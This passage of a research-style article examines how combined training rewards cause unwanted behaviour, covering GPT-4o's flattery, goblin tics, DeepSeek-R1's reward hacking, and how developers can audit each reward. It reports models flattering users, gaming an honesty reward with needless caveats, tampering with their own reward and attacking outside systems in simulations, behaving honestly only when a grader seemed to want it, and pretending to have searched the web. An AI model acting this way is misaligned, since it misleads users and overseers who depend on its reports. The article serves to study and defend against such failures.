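$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term penalises steep slopes, so training favours broad, flat peaks in the reward over narrow ones. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, a sudden jump in the score is probably a mistake, such as a judge accepting a wrong answer because of its formatting. In the run where a small Qwen model learned to fool its judge, the slope rose sharply just as real accuracy collapsed.

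Gradient regularisation prevented that collapse. It also did better than a KL penalty in training on human preferences, and it stopped a mathematics model from concentrating too much on the format reward. That last result suggests that it can reduce a takeover by one reward without changing how the rewards are combined.

The theory behind the penalty assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and Ackermann and colleagues don't rule out convergence to a region that is flat but wrong. The nine-token guesses that Li and colleagues report may lie in such a region. Once every answer is short, the brevity reward is the same for all of them and adds nothing to the slope, so the penalty does little to move the model out.

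## Unwanted behaviour in released models trained on several rewards

Developers of commercial models have publicly explained several failures that involved one reward among many, but mostly without publishing the weights or a comparison run. This makes their explanations harder to check than those for the laboratory collapses, where researchers retrained the same small model under different rewards.

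### Flattery in GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the rewards OpenAI already used. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

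Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably increased the flattery further.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6, and any two by 0.2, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

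A new reward can also weaken the others even if their weights stay the same. Under GRPO, a reward used alone has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. Adding one uncorrelated reward with the same spread lowers that correlation to 0.71, and adding two lowers it to 0.58. OpenAI did not say which training method it used.

The usual evaluations mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic, also seemed to like it. But A/B tests at OpenAI relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would do well on both the tests and the reward. No test in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI released it because users had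 responded well.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and began adding flattery tests to its release process.

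By this account, the new reward weakened the influence of the primary one and was itself biased towards agreement. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published earlier the same week, put more emphasis on the bias, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. If the main problem was that users gave a thumbs-up before seeing where the advice led, OpenAI needed a better measure of satisfaction, but if it was the weakened primary reward, restoring that reward's influence might have been enough. OpenAI called its fuller explanation an early assessment and published no training run without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much each problem contributed.

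### Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

Several later models developed a stranger habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when the increase was larger and OpenAI looked for a cause.

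ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it. The personality had a written prompt describing a playful, knowledgeable mentor. This explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit of mentioning goblins.

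OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Using the same task matters because a request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins whatever the reward. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

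This is good evidence of which reward was responsible, but weaker evidence of why. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. A developer could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the answer again. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much mentioning a goblin raised the score.

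OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Training updates the same parameters whatever the prompt, so a habit learned under one prompt can appear under others. The company also used outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for later models to imitate. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too.

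OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the model's prompt in Codex.

The goblins were an inherited flaw, because one reward favoured them by itself and the combination passed them on. Nothing suggests a takeover, in which the models would have neglected their tasks to write about goblins. The case also shows that a reward applied only to certain prompts can affect behaviour on others.

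### Language and preference rewards in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, one of two models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The model became good at mathematics and programming, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Neither reward scored language, so mixing languages did not lower the model's reward.

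R1's training added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language. If a correct answer earns 1 point, this reward can't put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one in the same format. For example, a correct answer with half its words in the wrong language gets 1.5 points before the format reward, while a wrong answer entirely in the right language gets 1. But when every answer to a prompt is wrong, the language reward can still determine which answers GRPO reinforces.

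DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward to measure its effect on performance. The model increasingly mixed languages without the reward, but its language consistency stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read. This compromise looks acceptable, and DeepSeek published a comparison that shows roughly how much performance was lost, although only on a much smaller model than R1.

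R1's final stage of reinforcement learning added two learned rewards, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek writes the total reward as a sum, but the main reward depends on the type of prompt.

| Type of prompt | Main reward | Also added |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and logic | Accuracy check | Format, language consistency |
| General, from the helpfulness data | Preference model | Format, language consistency |
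| General, from the safety data | Safe-or-unsafe model | Format, language consistency |

No answer receives both an accuracy score and a preference score, and GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately. The balance between accuracy and preference therefore depends mainly on how many general prompts the training includes, and for how long.

In the final stage of 1,700 steps, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards and general prompts only for the last 400. Guo and colleagues explain that longer training on these rewards may lead to reward hacking. They show a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell.

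The developers had already tried to remove some biases from the preference model. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each of its 66,000 training pairs four times, with the answers in random order. The preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so that the preference model wouldn't simply learn to favour long ones. These precautions evidently weren't enough to allow unlimited training.

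DeepSeek attributes the hacking to systematic biases or errors in the reward model, which would make it an inherited flaw. The fall in programming performance could also be a takeover, in which training improves the preference score at the expense of accuracy. The published curves don't distinguish between these explanations.

The released model avoided that decline. Over the final stage, its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The ArenaHard gain is weaker evidence than it looks because DeepSeek had used the benchmark's prompt format to collect the judgments that trained its preference model, so the benchmark and the reward probably had some of the same biases. There is no published version of R1 trained on preference rewards for the full 1,700 steps, so the evidence for the 400-step limit is the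 separate hacking run.

### Caveats in Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic found a similar problem in Claude Mythos Preview while still training it. The model kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. It was also writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, which discarded three days of training. Anthropic then changed the training environments, meaning the tasks and the programs that score them.

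The caveats came from a flaw in the reward. Admitting uncertainty is often a sign of honesty, but the reward evidently also gave credit for caveats that served no purpose. The notes to the reviewer had spread, as the goblins did, from tasks whose prompts included a reviewer to tasks whose prompts did not.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. By contrast, DeepSeek designed R1's safety reward to score the model's reasoning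 as well as its answer.

To see what such flaws can lead to, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function to succeed at its tasks. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment suggests that training on many separate flaws can make a model generally willing to cheat. But all 80 environments were exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a few such environments do in a normal training mixture.

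### Why a new optimum is hard to recognise

None of these four cases is clearly a new optimum. GPT-4o's flattery appeared when OpenAI combined changes that had each passed their own tests, but those tests assessed changes to a training process that already had several rewards. To show a new optimum, OpenAI would have had to train on each reward alone and find that none produced flattery. Training on the thumbs reward alone probably would have produced it.

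Public accounts may also under-represent new optima because users rarely notice when a model leaves something out, though they do notice a goblin or a compliment. If a medical assistant omitted a drug warning, as in the three-outcome example, few users would know. A company that did notice might blame a gap in the model's knowledge and not look at its rewards.

### Tracking each reward separately

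The goblin audit works for any behaviour that a developer can detect in an answer. For each reward $k$, compare the average score of answers that show the behaviour with the average score of answers to the same prompt that don't:

$$\Delta_k = \text{mean}(R_k \mid \text{behaviour}) - \text{mean}(R_k \mid \text{no behaviour})$$

If the combined reward is a weighted sum, the differences add up exactly:

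$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \sum_k w_k \Delta_k$$

Suppose flattering answers average 1 point less than honest ones under the primary reward and 0.6 points more under a thumbs reward. If both rewards have a weight of 1, honest answers score 0.4 points higher in total. If the thumbs reward's weight rises to 2, flattering answers score 0.2 points higher. A developer who logs each reward separately can trace this change to the thumbs reward without any extra training, whereas a log of the total alone would show only that the difference had changed. Rewards combined through gates or minimums can't be separated as neatly, but a developer can still compare the individual scores.

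This audit can mislead when the problem is a new optimum. In the three-outcome example, suppose the model gives A and B, the two answers with the drug warning, equally often. Their average score is 0.5 under each source, while C, which omits the warning, scores 0.6 under both. The audit would show both rewards scoring the omission 0.1 higher, as if both had the same flaw. But C scores 0.4 below the best answer under each source, so neither source ranks it first. An audit should therefore include each reward's highest-scoring answers as well as the averages.

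Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have begun to develop more general measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

All of these comparisons require someone to choose a behaviour to look for. OpenAI included goblins in its first check only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for them to be included. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) offers a way to find exploits that nobody has thought of. One language model carries out tasks under a system prompt. A stronger model reads the answers and their rewards, then rewrites the prompt to raise the reward. After many rounds, the prompt describes in ordinary language what the reward favours.

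In one test, the reward depended on agreeing with the user's delusional ideas when the simulated user trusted AI, and on giving reasonable answers when the user was sceptical. The optimised prompts stated this difference explicitly. Across three tasks, prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack more consistently than the written reasoning of models that had learned it through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also took roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimisation. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the bad instructions from the prompts, the training reward fell and the true reward rose.

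The conditions were favourable because the tricks were simple enough to carry out without reasoning, and most runs told the stronger model to look for exploits. To check a combined reward, a developer could optimise a separate prompt against each source and another against the total. An instruction that appeared only in the prompt for the total would be a sign of a new optimum.

### Training with one reward removed

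An audit shows which rewards are correlated with a behaviour, and retraining without a reward tests whether that reward caused it. DeepSeek ran this test for its language reward, but OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and the goblins don't report one.

When there are many rewards, removing any one of them can fix a problem that they cause together. In the GPT-4o illustration with three changes worth 0.4 points each, removing any one change puts the honest answer ahead again by 0.2 points. A developer who tried only the first removal would blame that change, although removing either of the others would also have worked. Trying every removal takes one extra run per reward, and finding rewards that cause the problem only in pairs takes many more.

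Using a smaller model takes less compute, but the result may not hold for a larger one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a small weight on the negative-answer reward was harmless for one Qwen model but disastrous for a smaller one.

The comparison run also needs training data that doesn't contain the unwanted behaviour. If OpenAI had removed the Nerdy reward but kept the examples containing goblins, the next model could have learned the habit by imitation, and the reward would have seemed not to be the cause. Anthropic avoided this by restarting from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour, which is possible only if the developer saves checkpoints often and notices the problem early.

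### Tests that training did not use

DeepSeek's reward-hacking run was easy to recognise because programming contests measure something the helpfulness reward doesn't. When the training reward rises but the evaluation score falls, as happened with Verma's search agent, Verma recommends first checking the separate parts of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour.

The outside test also has to be large enough. A ranking that Verma based on 36 examples changed when the test grew to 500. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and about 2 with 500.

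A test that differs from the training reward can still mislead if the model adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks a grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this tendency in checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a certain coding style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences.

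The difference between the copies showed how far the model followed the grader, and this difference tended to grow over training. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded. A high honesty score from such a model may show only that it inferred the test's purpose. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend auditing checkpoints during training as well as the finished model.

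Another approach is to make the test look like ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used language model graders to look for misbehaviour. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations.

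A retrospective check showed that the replays would have revealed a new problem in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model was using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. But the replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one. They also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

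Replaying conversations with the updated GPT-4o before its release would probably have produced many flattering replies, but whether anyone noticed would have depended on the graders. Like the A/B test, a grader that favoured agreement as users did could have passed them.
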